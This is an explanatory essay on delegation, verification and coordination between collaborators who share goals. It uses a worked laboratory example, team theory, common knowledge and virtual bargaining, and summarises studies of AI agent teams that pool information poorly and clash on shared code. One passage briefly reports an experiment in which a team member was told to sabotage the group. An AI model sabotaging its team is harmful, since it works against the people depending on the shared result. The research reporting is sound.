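# Delegated judgement and verification between collaborators who share goals

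## What can still go wrong when collaborators want the same thing?

Delegated judgement means letting someone else use their own judgement to make a decision on one's behalf, without approving the choice beforehand. Verification means making an effort to check whether their decision or work is right before relying on it. Much of the economics of delegation concerns people whose interests conflict, such as an owner and a hired manager. But two people who want exactly the same outcome can also delegate decisions badly, or check each other too much or too little, and remedies for dishonesty do little to prevent these mistakes. Economists, decision theorists and psychologists have worked on this problem. Researchers who set AI agents (language models that can act, for instance by editing files) to work in pairs and teams have recently studied it too.

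Two colleagues, Ana and Ben, run a small laboratory. Ana has prepared a batch of samples and booked a measuring instrument for tomorrow morning, but tonight she is on a long flight. Ben can run the batch or postpone it. Running a clean batch gains the laboratory 10 points. Running a contaminated one wastes the reagents and yields misleading data, a loss of 20 points. Postponing gains and loses nothing. Ana is the delegator and Ben the delegate, and all numbers about them are illustrative.

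### Ben's decision in numbers

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If one in five of Ana's batches is contaminated, running this one is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, compared with zero for postponing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) defines a rational choice as the act with the highest expected payoff, given what the agent knows.

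Ben may learn something after Ana leaves that changes what he should do. Before loading the samples, he checks the control, a sample that should read near zero, and it reads high. Suppose 90 per cent of contaminated batches and 20 per cent of clean ones give a high control. Out of 100 batches, 18 of the 20 contaminated ones and 16 of the 80 clean ones would then give a high reading. By Bayes' rule, the probability of contamination has risen from 20 per cent to 18/34, or about 53 per cent. Running the batch is now worth 0.47 × 10 − 0.53 × 20, or about −5.9 points, so Ben should postpone. If the control had read normally, the probability would have fallen to 2/66, or about 3 per cent, and running the batch would have been worth about 9 points. Ana's instruction to run the batch was good when she left for the airport but had become wrong by the evening, even though she and Ben still had the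 same aims.

### Strict and loose shared goals

Ana and Ben share goals in the strict sense if they get the same score as each other in every outcome. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives the example of two drivers who meet on a narrow road. Both score 1 if they both swerve left or both swerve right, and both score 0 if they choose differently.

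People can want the same thing without sharing a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identical preferences from merely symmetric ones. Two people competing for a single prize have symmetric preferences, while two teammates who win or lose together have identical ones. The paper adds that humans rarely have strictly identical preferences, since two players on the same team both want to win but each may also want to score the deciding point. Such teammates share a goal only in a loose sense, because they have the same broad aim but different priorities.

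When outcomes are uncertain, collaborators have to agree on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Ana and Ben might agree that a good run is best, a postponement next and a spoiled run worst. But Ben would have to explain the waste to the funder, so he counts a spoiled run as a loss of 60. Before the control reading, he therefore values running at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, and he postpones a batch that Ana would have run, even though they agree on the facts.

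Several results on delegation require collaborators to share goals in the strict sense. Team theory, the economics of groups with one objective and scattered information, depends on this assumption. Radner (2018) defines a team by common beliefs as well as common interests, so differences of opinion within a team come from differences in evidence. Assistance games, where only one player knows what the common payoff rewards, also need the strict assumption. Theorems on when to defer to a better-informed delegate need it too, because they assume that the delegate chooses by the delegator's payoffs. Virtual bargaining, which means working out what the parties would agree to if they could negotiate, also covers people whose priorities differ. Experiments on how accurately people choose for others don't need the strict assumption either.

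### Four sources of loss

Even with strict sharing, the laboratory can lose points because the two collaborators know different things, one judges better than the other, one misreads what the other wants, or their actions make sense separately but do not fit together.

The high control reading is a case of different information. Talking often fails to fix this problem, though it should. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for office, each with 16 characteristics rated positive, neutral or negative. Every member earned the same amount, a dollar for each positive characteristic of the group's choice minus fifty cents for each negative one. In one version, the best candidate was worth $6 and a decoy $2. Each student saw only ten characteristics per candidate, and for the best one these included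 all four negatives but just two of the eight positives. Based on what any one student saw, the best candidate was worth nothing and the decoy $3.50, although the four students together had all the information.

Almost all groups that could bring their notes to the discussion agreed on the best candidate, while groups working from memory did worse than guessing. In a second experiment, the researchers shortened the material so that, at the students' average rate of recall, a little over 75 per cent of groups should have found the best option, but only 35 per cent did. Mistakes of memory explained most of the shortfall. Group members corrected each other's mistakes about facts that all four had read, but nobody could correct a student's mistake about something only she had read. Since the shared facts favoured a worse option, these honest corrections kept pushing groups towards the wrong choice.

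AI groups fail in a similar way. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on communication among AI agents, summarises a study in which Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) ran 15 language models on a test called HiddenBench. Groups that together held enough information to answer correctly still settled on wrong answers, and larger or better-reasoning models did not reliably pool their information better.

Collaborators who share goals and all the facts can still differ in competence. Ana might recognise a control reading as a harmless fault in one reagent, while Ben mistakes it for contamination. The obvious remedy is to let the better judge decide, and human teams do reach their expert's level once they know who the expert is, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026). The AI teams in the paper's own experiments did not. Four models discussed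 each question for four rounds and then voted. On sets of difficult questions, the teams scored between 6.3 and 41.1 per cent below their best member, and telling them who knew most did not close the gap. Judging by the transcripts, members compromised by averaging the expert's view with everyone else's. The strongest models in those teams, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, have since had successors. Averaging did limit the damage from a member whom the researchers had told to sabotage the team, but collaborators who really share goals have no saboteur to fear, so for them it has mostly drawbacks.

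A collaborator who misunderstands what the other wants can seem disobedient. Ana's last message before boarding is "Don't lose the slot." Ben thinks she wants the instrument used no matter what, so he runs the doubtful batch, but she meant him to keep the booking and run something else. Ben shares Ana's goal but is mistaken about what would achieve it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes one way this happens, which researchers first studied in aviation and then in medicine. A senior person overestimates what a junior colleague knows and so gives an incomplete request, and a wide enough gap in authority keeps the junior from questioning it.

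Collaborators who both understand the aim can still act in ways that conflict. Ben moves the samples to the spare freezer to save them while Ana, from the airport, tells the technician to defrost that freezer. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, measured this kind of loss in programming, where it can be distinguished from inability to do the task. They gave two AI agents one request each for the same program. One request might ask for a list that ignores capital letters when sorting, the other for an option to sort in descending order. A programmer can satisfy both, but if two agents each rewrite the same line, only one request will be satisfied. On pairs of requests that clashed in this way, a single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and holding both requests succeeded 62 per cent of the time. Two such agents,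 each unaware of the other, succeeded 16 per cent of the time. Splitting the work therefore added roughly 46 percentage points of failure to the 38 already present with a single agent.

Telling the agents that a peer existed did not help significantly, and a channel for messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents mostly wrote to each other about the right things, but they read the messages too late, or agreed on a design and did not follow it. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found much the same with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pairs succeeded on 25 per cent of tasks, around half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. Messages reduced clashing edits but did not raise the success rate, and agents often held false expectations about what their partner planned or had seen. In practice, the four sources mix, and a failure to coordinate often starts as a difference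 in information.

### What both know, and what both know that both know

Collaborators can fail to coordinate even when they all understand the payoffs perfectly. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that this understanding is not enough when several combinations of choices are stable, meaning that nobody gains by departing from one alone. Two drivers may know that they must pull to the same side, for example, but not which side. Hammond and colleagues tested a version of this problem with AI models that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Models untrained on any local custom failed in 2 of 40 simulations. After one was trained on the American custom of pulling right and the other on the Indian custom of pulling left, they failed in 31 of 40. The experimenters created this clash deliberately, so the result doesn't estimate how often such clashes occur, but it shows that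 two competent drivers with the same aim can still block the road.

Each collaborator needs to know what the other knows. A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, every student arrives for class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. If one student says so aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge.

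Collaborators can fail to coordinate even when both have the information they need, because neither knows that the other has it. Suppose the instrument's manager writes to Ana and Ben separately to move their slot from nine o'clock to eight. Both read the message, but neither is sure the other has seen it, so each comes at nine to meet the other and they lose the slot. One message addressed to both would have prevented this.

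People can learn something new from an announcement of what they already see. Two diners have sauce on their faces, and each sees the other's but not her own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped her face. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen that, realized that she herself was the messy one, and wiped her face at the first ring. So both wipe their faces at the second ring.

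People handle the distinction between shared and common knowledge badly. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports three experiments in which 802 participants played a two-person coordination game. Players could have several layers of "I know that you know" without reaching common knowledge. They tried to coordinate even when they had very few layers, despite heavy penalties for a mismatch. A colleague who feels sure that "we both know" something may therefore still lack the common knowledge that coordination requires.

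### Checking to deter and checking to find mistakes

A better-known difficulty with delegation is the principal-agent problem. The economist Michael Jensen, quoted in Perlego's *What is the Principal-Agent Problem?*, describes a principal who engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always serve the principal's, and the principal responds with incentives and with monitoring "designed to limit the aberrant activities of the agent." Tomašev and colleagues add that such an agent may withhold information.

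That kind of monitoring works through the threat of being caught. Suppose a technician saves 5 points of effort by skipping a cleaning step but loses 50 if Ana catches him. If she checks one job in ten, then on average he breaks even by skipping (0.1 × 50 = 5), and if she checks more often, he loses. So checking a few jobs protects all of them, including the ones nobody checks.

The threat of surprise checks and punishment, useful against a shirker, doesn't improve Ben's work for Ana, because he already wants to get it right. If he errs in 8 decisions out of 100 and Ana checks ten at random, she finds fewer than one of his mistakes on average, and the rest stand. A check between collaborators who share goals helps only by finding mistakes. It therefore belongs where mistakes are likely and serious, and it needs a checker who can see what the delegate missed. Ben also has every reason to tell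 Ana where he felt unsure, which an agent with something to hide would not do.

From outside, collaborators who share goals can look like collaborators who don't. *The principal's other problems* (Hendry, 2002) assumes that agents are honest and dutiful, but reaches essentially the same predictions as standard agency theory, with one exception. Heavy monitoring in a firm is therefore weak evidence that anybody there is cheating. When goals are shared only loosely, conflicting interests can still cause some problems. If Ben cares more about finishing on time than Ana does, she may have to use her checks to restrain his haste as well as to catch his mistakes.

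### What Ana and Ben have to decide

Before boarding, Ana can agree with Ben on an explicit rule, such as postponing whenever the control reads above a certain level, or she can leave the decision to his judgement. With the rule, she knows what he will do and can plan around it, but he cannot respond to anything she didn't foresee. Team theory compares the two options by their expected payoff.

During the night, while Ana is out of reach, another laboratory offers Ben a swap of slots. He can wait to ask her and perhaps lose the offer, or he can act alone, which means taking an action that affects them both without consulting her first. Acting alone differs from delegated judgement in that Ana never gave him this decision to make.

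When Ana lands, she can rely on what Ben did or check it. Tomašev and colleagues use "verifiability" for how hard it is to validate a task's outcome and how many resources that takes. It ranges from mathematical proofs, which are easy to validate, to open-ended research, which is hard. Ana can look at Ben's photograph of the control in a minute, but preparing and measuring the batch again would take a day that she may want for something else.

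## When is an explicit rule better than separate judgement?

Team theory can be used to compare an explicit rule with separate judgement because both can be scored by the team's expected payoff. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) chose the team as a particularly simple kind of organisation to study first. He and Roy Radner later developed the theory in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972).

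### The team decision problem

*Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) describes a team whose members are each responsible for certain decisions. The payoff depends on these decisions and on facts that nobody knows at the outset, although everyone assigns them the same probabilities. Before anyone learns more about these facts, the team chooses a decision function for each member, which specifies what that member will do for each thing he or she might learn. The team chooses all the functions together to maximize the expected payoff. Each member then learns something about the facts and acts as the function specifies.

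For Ana and Ben, this means choosing two functions, f and g, to maximise

E[u(s, f(x), g(y))]

where s is the true state of the world, x is what Ana learns about it, y is what Ben learns, u is their common payoff, and E is the average over all the states that might occur.

A decision function can ignore everything Ana knows, as in "Ana always books the instrument", or depend entirely on what she knows, as in "Ana books if her job is urgent". The choice between rule and judgement is therefore about how much each person's action should depend on what only that person can see.

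### One test rig and two jobs

Ana and Ben share a test rig with one free slot a day. Each morning, each of them privately learns whether their own job is urgent, worth 3 points to the laboratory, or routine, worth 1. Each job is equally likely to be urgent or routine, regardless of the other. If exactly one of them books the slot, the laboratory gets the value of that person's job. It gets nothing if both book, because the bookings cancel out, or if neither does, because the rig stands idle.

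Each person would naturally book the slot when their own job is urgent. They could instead follow a fixed rule that the slot is Ana's, or discuss it each morning. The four combinations of urgent and non-urgent jobs are equally likely.

| Ana's job | Ben's job | Both book if urgent | Ana always books | They talk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Urgent | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Urgent | Routine | 3 | 3 | 3 |
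| Routine | Urgent | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Routine | Routine | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **1.5** | **2** | **2.5, less the cost of talking** |

The fixed rule sometimes gives the slot to Ana's routine job while Ben's urgent one waits, but it never wastes the slot. It earns half a point more than the habit, even though it uses nothing that either of them knows.

Neither Ana nor Ben could find this improvement by reviewing only their own conduct, because "book if urgent" is person-by-person optimal, meaning that no member can improve the result by changing only their own strategy. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2017) uses the term as a synonym for "Nash equilibrium" from game theory.

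To check this, suppose Ben follows the habit, so he books on half of all days. When Ana's job is routine, she averages 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 by booking and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by staying away, so she should stay away. When her job is urgent, she averages 1.5 either way. She can't do better than by following the habit, and the same holds for Ben.

When urgent and routine jobs are equally likely, Ana does equally well on urgent days whether or not she books. She could therefore stop booking altogether at no loss, and Ben would then gain by booking every day. If only 40 per cent of jobs were urgent, Ana would lose by making any change alone, since on an urgent day booking would earn 1.8 points and not booking 1.2. The habit would earn 1.44 points a day and the fixed rule 1.8, but to switch, Ana would have to start booking routine jobs and Ben would have to stop booking urgent ones, both on the same day.

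With even odds, they can earn at most 2 points without communicating. Each has four possible decision functions (book always, never, only if urgent, only if routine), and none of the 16 pairs earns more. Tossing a coin each morning for the slot would be fairer but still earn 2. Yüksel and Saldi prove that shared random signals of this kind never improve a team whose members cannot affect what the others observe.

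Talking first is worthwhile only if it takes away less than 0.5 points, the difference between 2.5 and 2. Colleagues who compared it with their present habit, which earns 1.5, would accept a loss of up to a full point, twice what talking is worth. A rule that both must approve every booking is a form of talking first, so the same limit applies.

The conversation can be as short as one message. Ana takes the slot if her job is urgent, and otherwise writes to Ben that it is his. He then books whatever job he has. This earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5, as much as a full discussion. But Ben has to read the message in time, and the AI agents that Mediratta and colleagues paired up for programming often failed to read messages in time. If Ben reads it in time with probability r, and leaves the slot alone otherwise, the arrangement earns 1.5 + r. It beats the fixed rule only if he reads more than half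 of her messages in time.

### Changes that favour judgement

In the original example, a clash is disastrous, an urgent job is worth only three times as much as a routine one, and both people want the same slot. Separate judgement does better if any of these conditions changes.

| Version of the example | Ana always books | Both book if urgent | They talk first, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
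| Original | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| A clash loses only a fifth of the value | 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Urgent jobs are rare but worth 10 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.24 |
| A rig each, at 2 points per booking | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the second version, Ana and Ben sort out any clash at the rig, and the laboratory still gets 80 per cent of the value of the better job. "Book if urgent" now narrowly beats the fixed rule. Combining the two does better still. If Ana books every day and Ben books only when his job is urgent, they earn 2.2. Many workplace rules likewise set a default and allow an exception for cases that only one person can recognise.

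In the third version, one job in five is urgent. Each person's private knowledge is now more valuable, because it separates a job worth 10 points from one worth 1, and both jobs are urgent on only one day in 25. Judgement therefore beats the fixed rule, but talking would add another 1.04 points, mostly because the rig would no longer sit idle when both jobs are routine. Ana and Ben should rely on judgement here only if talking would lose them more than 1.04 points.

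In the last version, each person has their own rig, so their choices no longer affect each other. Every booking uses technician time worth 2 points, so booking gains 1 point for an urgent job and loses 1 for a routine one. Each person's best choice depends only on their own job. Separate judgement therefore gives the highest possible score, and communication would not raise it, even if no points were deducted for communicating.

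Talking can delay a decision. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, note that economists usually let messages about prices and demands go back and forth until everybody knows enough to make the best decision. They study what happens when the decisions have to come sooner. If the slot goes to another laboratory at nine o'clock, a conversation that would end at half past nine is no use, however little effort it takes.

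### A rule that leaves room for private knowledge

Arrow describes a case in which the best rule sets a limit and leaves the rest to each member. Several managers each hold a stock of one resource. One unit of a joint product takes one unit of every resource, and units that a manager holds back have a smaller value in some other use. Each manager knows only the size of their own stock. Arrow proves that the best rule is a single ceiling for everyone. Each manager commits their whole stock up to the ceiling and holds back anything above it. The ceiling keeps a manager with a large stock from committing units that the others probably cannot match.

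Suppose Ana supplies samples and Ben supplies reagent kits, and each test takes one of both. Either stock may be anything from 0 to 10, with every amount equally likely. A completed test is worth 1 point, and a sample or kit held back is worth 0.3. Raising the ceiling by one unit yields one more test only if both have more than the ceiling. But it takes a unit away from the other use of anyone who has more, whether or not the partner can match it. At a ceiling of c, the chance that one person has more is 1 − c/10, and the chance that both do is that number squared. The gain and the loss balance when

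(1 − c/10)² = 2 × 0.3 × (1 − c/10)

which gives c = 4. With this ceiling the laboratory earns about 3.69 points on average, against 3.33 if both commit everything. If they compared stocks first, they would earn 4.33, so comparing is worth up to 0.64.

As a middle course, each manager can send a rough report of the stock to a central office, which then recalculates the ceiling. More informative reports raise the expected payoff and presumably cost more. Arrow calls the choice of how much to report important but difficult, and he finds little to say about it in general.

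### When it is enough for each to improve their own part

The test rig has two good arrangements, "Ana always books" and "Ben always books", with worse ones in between, so a pair can get stuck at 1.5 points. Radner proved in 1962 that a team can't get stuck this way if the payoff is concave, meaning that a compromise between two combinations of actions never does worse than the average of the two. *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) restates the theorem for payoffs that are concave and smooth. Under some technical conditions, any decision functions that pass the first-order test for a person-by-person optimum are also the best for the whole team.

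Radner's result is most precise when the payoff is quadratic, so that losses grow with the square of an error, and all the uncertain quantities jointly follow a normal distribution. Exactly one set of decision functions is then best, and each function is linear, meaning that a member multiplies what he or she observes by a fixed number and may add another.

Say Ana and Ben each control a heater in one half of the laboratory. The room needs a correction θ, which varies around zero with a variance of 1. Each reads a thermometer whose error has the same variance and is independent of the other's. Half the variation in a reading is then error, so Ana's best estimate of θ is half her reading, and so is her best estimate of Ben's reading. Let the payoff be

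2θ(a + b) − a² − b² − 2qab

where a and b are the two corrections and q measures how far they duplicate each other. If each corrects by a share k of their own reading, the condition for an optimum is k + qk/2 = 1/2, so k = 1/(2 + q). Without duplication, each should correct by half the reading. If q is 0.5, each should correct by 40 per cent of it.

Ana and Ben could find the 40 per cent without solving an equation, by taking turns choosing the best reply to each other's last choice. If Ben starts at 50 per cent, Ana replies with 37.5, Ben then moves to about 40.6, and they soon settle at 40. In the booking problem, the same procedure could leave them with the worse habit.

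Whether Ana and Ben should read the same thermometer depends on how their actions combine. Ui reports a result that Jacques Crémer proved in 1990: shared knowledge is better than independent knowledge if and only if the members' actions reinforce each other. When the heaters duplicate each other's work (q = 0.5), Ana and Ben earn 0.8 with separate thermometers and 0.67 with a shared one. When their corrections reinforce each other (q = −0.5), they earn 1.33 with separate thermometers and 2 with a shared one, because moving together then matters more than having different errors.

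Simple rules become less reliable when one member's action changes what another observes. *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems* (Varaiya, 1972) describes Hans Witsenhausen's counterexample, a quadratic and Gaussian problem in which the best rule is not linear. Linear rules are best again if the member who acts later also knows everything the earlier member knew. For example, if Ben's thermometer stands beside Ana's heater, a fixed percentage may no longer be ideal for him unless he can also see what her thermometer read.

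### Why the best rule may be out of reach

Radner's theorem does not cover either-or decisions such as booking a slot. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, proved that finding the best decision functions for such decisions is NP-hard, even for a team of two members with two choices each, and even if every outcome counts only as a success or a failure. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the work growing explosively with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The test rig has only 16 pairs of decision functions because each person has two possible observations. With ten possible observations each, there would be about a million pairs, and with thirty there would be more than a billion billion.

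Tsitsiklis and Athans trace the difficulty to person-by-person optima, which are relatively easy to find, though there is no simple way to tell whether one of them is the best for the team. They also show that a problem can be hard even when nothing needs optimising. In this problem, the acceptable combinations of actions are listed for every situation, and the only question is whether the members can always reach one of them without communicating. The question can be settled quickly for two members with two choices each, but it becomes intractable as soon as one of them has a third choice or a third member joins. All of this difficulty comes from the information being split between the members, since a person who saw everything could look up the answer.

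These are worst cases, and Tsitsiklis and Athans acknowledge that an average case may matter more in practice. They also show that some problems have a structure that makes them easy. Suppose two sensors each send a yes or a no to a centre, which chooses between two hypotheses. If the sensors' errors are independent given the true hypothesis, each sensor needs only a cut-off on a scale of evidence. With ten possible readings each, that leaves 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of rules to compare instead of about a million. If the errors are related, cut-offs may no longer be the best rules, and the problem is hard again. Sequences of decisions over time are harder still. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* proves that no efficient general method can exist for them, even with only two agents.

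If Ana and Ben are writing rules in advance for adjusting quantities, and the harm from errors grows gradually, then by Radner's theorem they can start with any sensible rule and take turns improving it. If they face either-or choices in many different situations, they should expect to find a decent rule rather than the best one, because of the hardness result. Even if neither can improve their own part there, that is only weak evidence that the whole rule is good. Tsitsiklis and Athans suggest that messages may be worth sending even when they don't improve decisions, because they save the work of planning how to act without them. The 0.5-point limit on the penalty for talking leaves out this saving, so it is somewhat too strict when the rules are hard to work out.

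Varaiya had already observed that a team's best rule seemed to take considerably more computing than the best rule for a single decision-maker with all the information. He therefore thought designers would use team theory only where physical or institutional constraints forced them to decentralise. He suggested this might be why, seventeen years after Marschak's article, people kept citing the same two applied papers, one on airline reservations and one on a sales organisation.

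### The executives and the sugar plantation

In *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, MacCrimmon (1974) tested whether experienced people design teams as the theory recommends. He asked sixty business and government executives to recommend the best information system for a hypothetical sugar plantation. The system had to specify who should observe what, whom they should tell, and how they should decide. Six of the sixty recommended the system that team theory identifies as optimal. Few made any calculations, and most relied on rules of thumb, some of which contradicted each other.

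Some of the executives collected too little information, or designed systems in which nobody sent a decision centre information it needed. Others collected too much, paying for information that nobody used or that did not earn back its cost. In some designs, using information lowered the expected gross profit because the members' decisions depended on each other.

This last mistake is consistent with Ui's point that more information is always better when individuals have a common goal, because that point holds for a team that chooses its decision functions well, which includes ignoring information where necessary. The test rig example shows how the executives could lose by using the extra information. Telling Ana and Ben each morning how urgent their own jobs are does no harm if Ana books regardless, but if they both start to act on it, they drop from 2 points to 1.5.

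The study is a single exercise on paper. The ten per cent share of executives who found the exact optimum does not show how much profit the others lost, since a rule of thumb can come very close to the best design. The kinds of mistakes they made are more useful than that figure. Several come from treating each person's information separately, as Ana and Ben do when each reviews only their own bookings.

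### Who writes the rules, and whose probabilities count?

Team theory assumes that someone designs the decision functions before the work begins. Two people can do this themselves, but it takes time. The rule "Ana always books" gains Ana and Ben half a point a day over their habit, so if they spend an hour worth 5 points agreeing on it, they make up for that hour after ten days. When a decision will come up only once, agreeing on a rule takes about as much discussion as making the decision.

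The objection is stronger when Ana and Ben have had no chance to agree. "Ben always books" is just as good a rule as "Ana always books", so each has to guess which one the other has in mind. If they guess independently, exactly one of them books on half of all days, and they earn 1 point on average, less than the 1.5 they get from "book if urgent". The fixed rule beats separate judgement only because they agreed on it. Virtual bargaining could replace the meeting in some cases, but here they have no reason to pick Ana over Ben.

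The theory also depends on the common beliefs in Radner's definition of a team. It assumes a common prior, which means that the members start from the same probabilities. Varaiya calls the assumption crucial and says that it leaves out many important considerations that arise when expectations differ.

Suppose Ana believes that 80 per cent of her jobs and 20 per cent of Ben's are urgent, while Ben believes the reverse. Ana expects 2.6 points a day if the slot is always hers and 1.4 if it is always his. Ben expects the opposite. They value every outcome identically but disagree about which rule is better. If each has noticed their own emergencies more than the other's, they can count last month's urgent jobs together, and the theory applies again. If they still disagree after seeing the same records, they have no single expected payoff to maximise.

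They may still find a rule that both accept. If Ana takes the slot when her job is urgent and otherwise messages Ben that he can have it, the slot always goes to a job of the highest value available that day, whatever the true odds are. Each expects 2.68 points from this rule, before any deduction for sending the message. Each therefore prefers it to the other's fixed rule if the deduction is less than 1.28 points, and to their own if it is less than 0.08.

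## How can collaborators follow an agreement they never negotiated?

Ana and Ben can follow the rule "Ana always books" only if they have agreed on it beforehand. But many decisions come up before they have discussed anything, when one of them can't be reached. According to *Virtual bargaining* (Misyak and Chater, 2014), people in this position work out what they would agree to if they could bargain openly, and then act on it. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), a review of the research, adds that people often do this without consciously imagining a conversation.

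### Borrowing Ana's pump

Ben's vacuum pump fails one night while Ana is on a plane. Her pump is on her bench, but the laboratory doesn't let anyone use a colleague's equipment without asking. To work out what she would say, Ben lists his options, including some that would make up for the trouble to her. He then estimates how much better or worse off each option would leave the two of them, compared with leaving her pump alone.

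| Option | Ben's gain | Ana's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pump alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Borrow it and put it back | 10 | −1 | 9 | Ana refuses |
| Borrow it and recalibrate it | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Borrow it, recalibrate it and run two of her samples | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Next, Ben works out which agreement they would reach. Ana would refuse a plain loan because it leaves her worse off. To choose among the other options, Misyak and Chater provisionally multiply the parties' gains and take the option with the largest product, a measure from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. The last option has the largest product, 16. Ben then does his part by running Ana's samples along with his own and recalibrating the pump.

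The plain loan has the highest sum but leaves Ana worse off. If she and Ben shared goals strictly, each would count the laboratory's total of 9 as their own score, and she would tell him to take the pump and leave the calibration to her. The product would then select the same option as the sum, because squaring a positive common payoff doesn't change which option ranks first. So Ben has to know how closely his goals match Ana's before he can simulate the bargain.

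Misyak and Chater also require that neither party could gain by breaking the agreement and leaving the other worse off. With these numbers, Ben would gain six points and Ana would lose five if he skipped the recalibration and her samples. The agreement therefore holds only if something else stops him, such as concern for Ana's work or knowing that she will find the pump out of adjustment and stop lending him things.

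### Two people who must choose at once

Ben could borrow the pump without Ana doing anything at the time, but coordination is harder when both have to act at once. Suppose a measurement takes two people, the phones are down, and Ana and Ben set out from different buildings. They earn 2 points if both go to the new microscope, 1 if both go to the old one, and nothing if they miss each other. Game theorists call this the Hi-Lo game. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) reports that virtually all players in experiments choose the better option.

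Standard game theory can't explain why collaborators should follow an agreement they never negotiated. In that theory, each player should choose the best reply to what the other is likely to do. Ana should go to the new microscope if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Ben will be there. But Ben's choice depends on what he expects of her, which depends on what she expects of him, so this reasoning alone doesn't determine where either should go. If each expects the other at the old microscope, both are right to go there. That arrangement is person-by-person optimal, as the habit of booking when urgent was.

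Ana can't escape this circular reasoning by assuming that Ben is equally likely to go to either microscope. On that assumption, the new one is worth 1 point to her and the old one half a point, so she should choose the new one. But if this argument were sound, Ben would foresee her choice and certainly go to the new one, so the odds could not be even. Caring more about each other's scores wouldn't help either, because they already receive the same score in every outcome.

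Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the theory of team reasoning, in which each player asks what the pair wants and what her part in it is, rather than what she should do given what the other will probably do. Ana and Ben do best as a pair if they both go to the new microscope, so Ana goes there. If Ben reasons the same way, they meet.

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about when someone should reason like this. For Bacharach, it depends on whether the person happens to see the problem as "ours". Someone who does will pursue the best expected result for the team, even if their partner may be thinking only of themselves. For Sugden, everyone must stand to gain, and each person needs some assurance that the others will do their part.

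The disagreement matters when goals conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a lone defector earns 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. If the team's score is the sum of its members' scores, Bacharach's reasoner cooperates even with someone sure to defect, because the pair then earns 5 in total instead of 2, while Sugden's reasoner does not. When Ana and Ben strictly share goals, neither can lose points for the other's benefit, so Bacharach and Sugden disagree only about how sure each must be of the other.

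Ana and Ben would also choose the new microscope by virtual bargaining, since they would agree on it at once if they could talk. Gold and Colman object that nobody has made this agreement. They take the point from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", and they ask why Ana should expect Ben to keep an agreement he never made. This worries me less for collaborators with shared goals, who have no motive to break the agreement, though Ana still has to assume that Ben is imagining the same one.

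Team reasoning has a similar gap. Gold and Colman find no convincing argument that rationality alone requires a person to identify with a team.

Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022), in *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, partly answer this question by allowing the imagined bargainers to use only common ground, another term for common knowledge. Suppose two business rivals are about to sit at a restaurant table where one chair has the sea view. One of them lives far inland and rarely sees the sea. Each has privately learned about the other's situation, but neither knows what the other has learned, so the inland rival can't simply take the better chair. If she mentions on the way to the table that she hasn't seen the sea for 20 years, that fact becomes common ground and the bargain changes.

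Common ground can even settle a tie. The payoffs of the test rig give no reason to choose "Ana always books" over "Ben always books", but a sign-up sheet on the wall with Ana's name printed first might be enough to decide it. Misyak and Chater make a similar suggestion about two people who win a prize if they name the same make of car. If Ford comes to mind first for both, they may naturally settle on it.

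The Hi-Lo results are weak evidence for either theory, since a player who assumes the partner chooses at random also picks the better option. Misyak and Chater therefore tested a game in which virtual bargaining and best-reply reasoning lead to different choices. Eighteen students played a Prisoner's Dilemma and defected 92.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a "boobytrap" option, which worked like cooperation except that it took 1 point from its user and left a defecting partner with a score of −100.

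A best-reply reasoner never sets the trap, because plain cooperation always scores 1 point more. Without traps, both players should defect as before. Two people who could bargain would agree to set traps just often enough to make defection unprofitable, which with these payoffs is slightly more than one time in 14. The students set traps 21.7 per cent of the time and defected only 8.9 per cent of the time. These results fit virtual bargaining better than best-reply reasoning, but the sample was small, and students who simply liked to see a defector lose might have behaved the same way.

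### A signal that reverses its meaning

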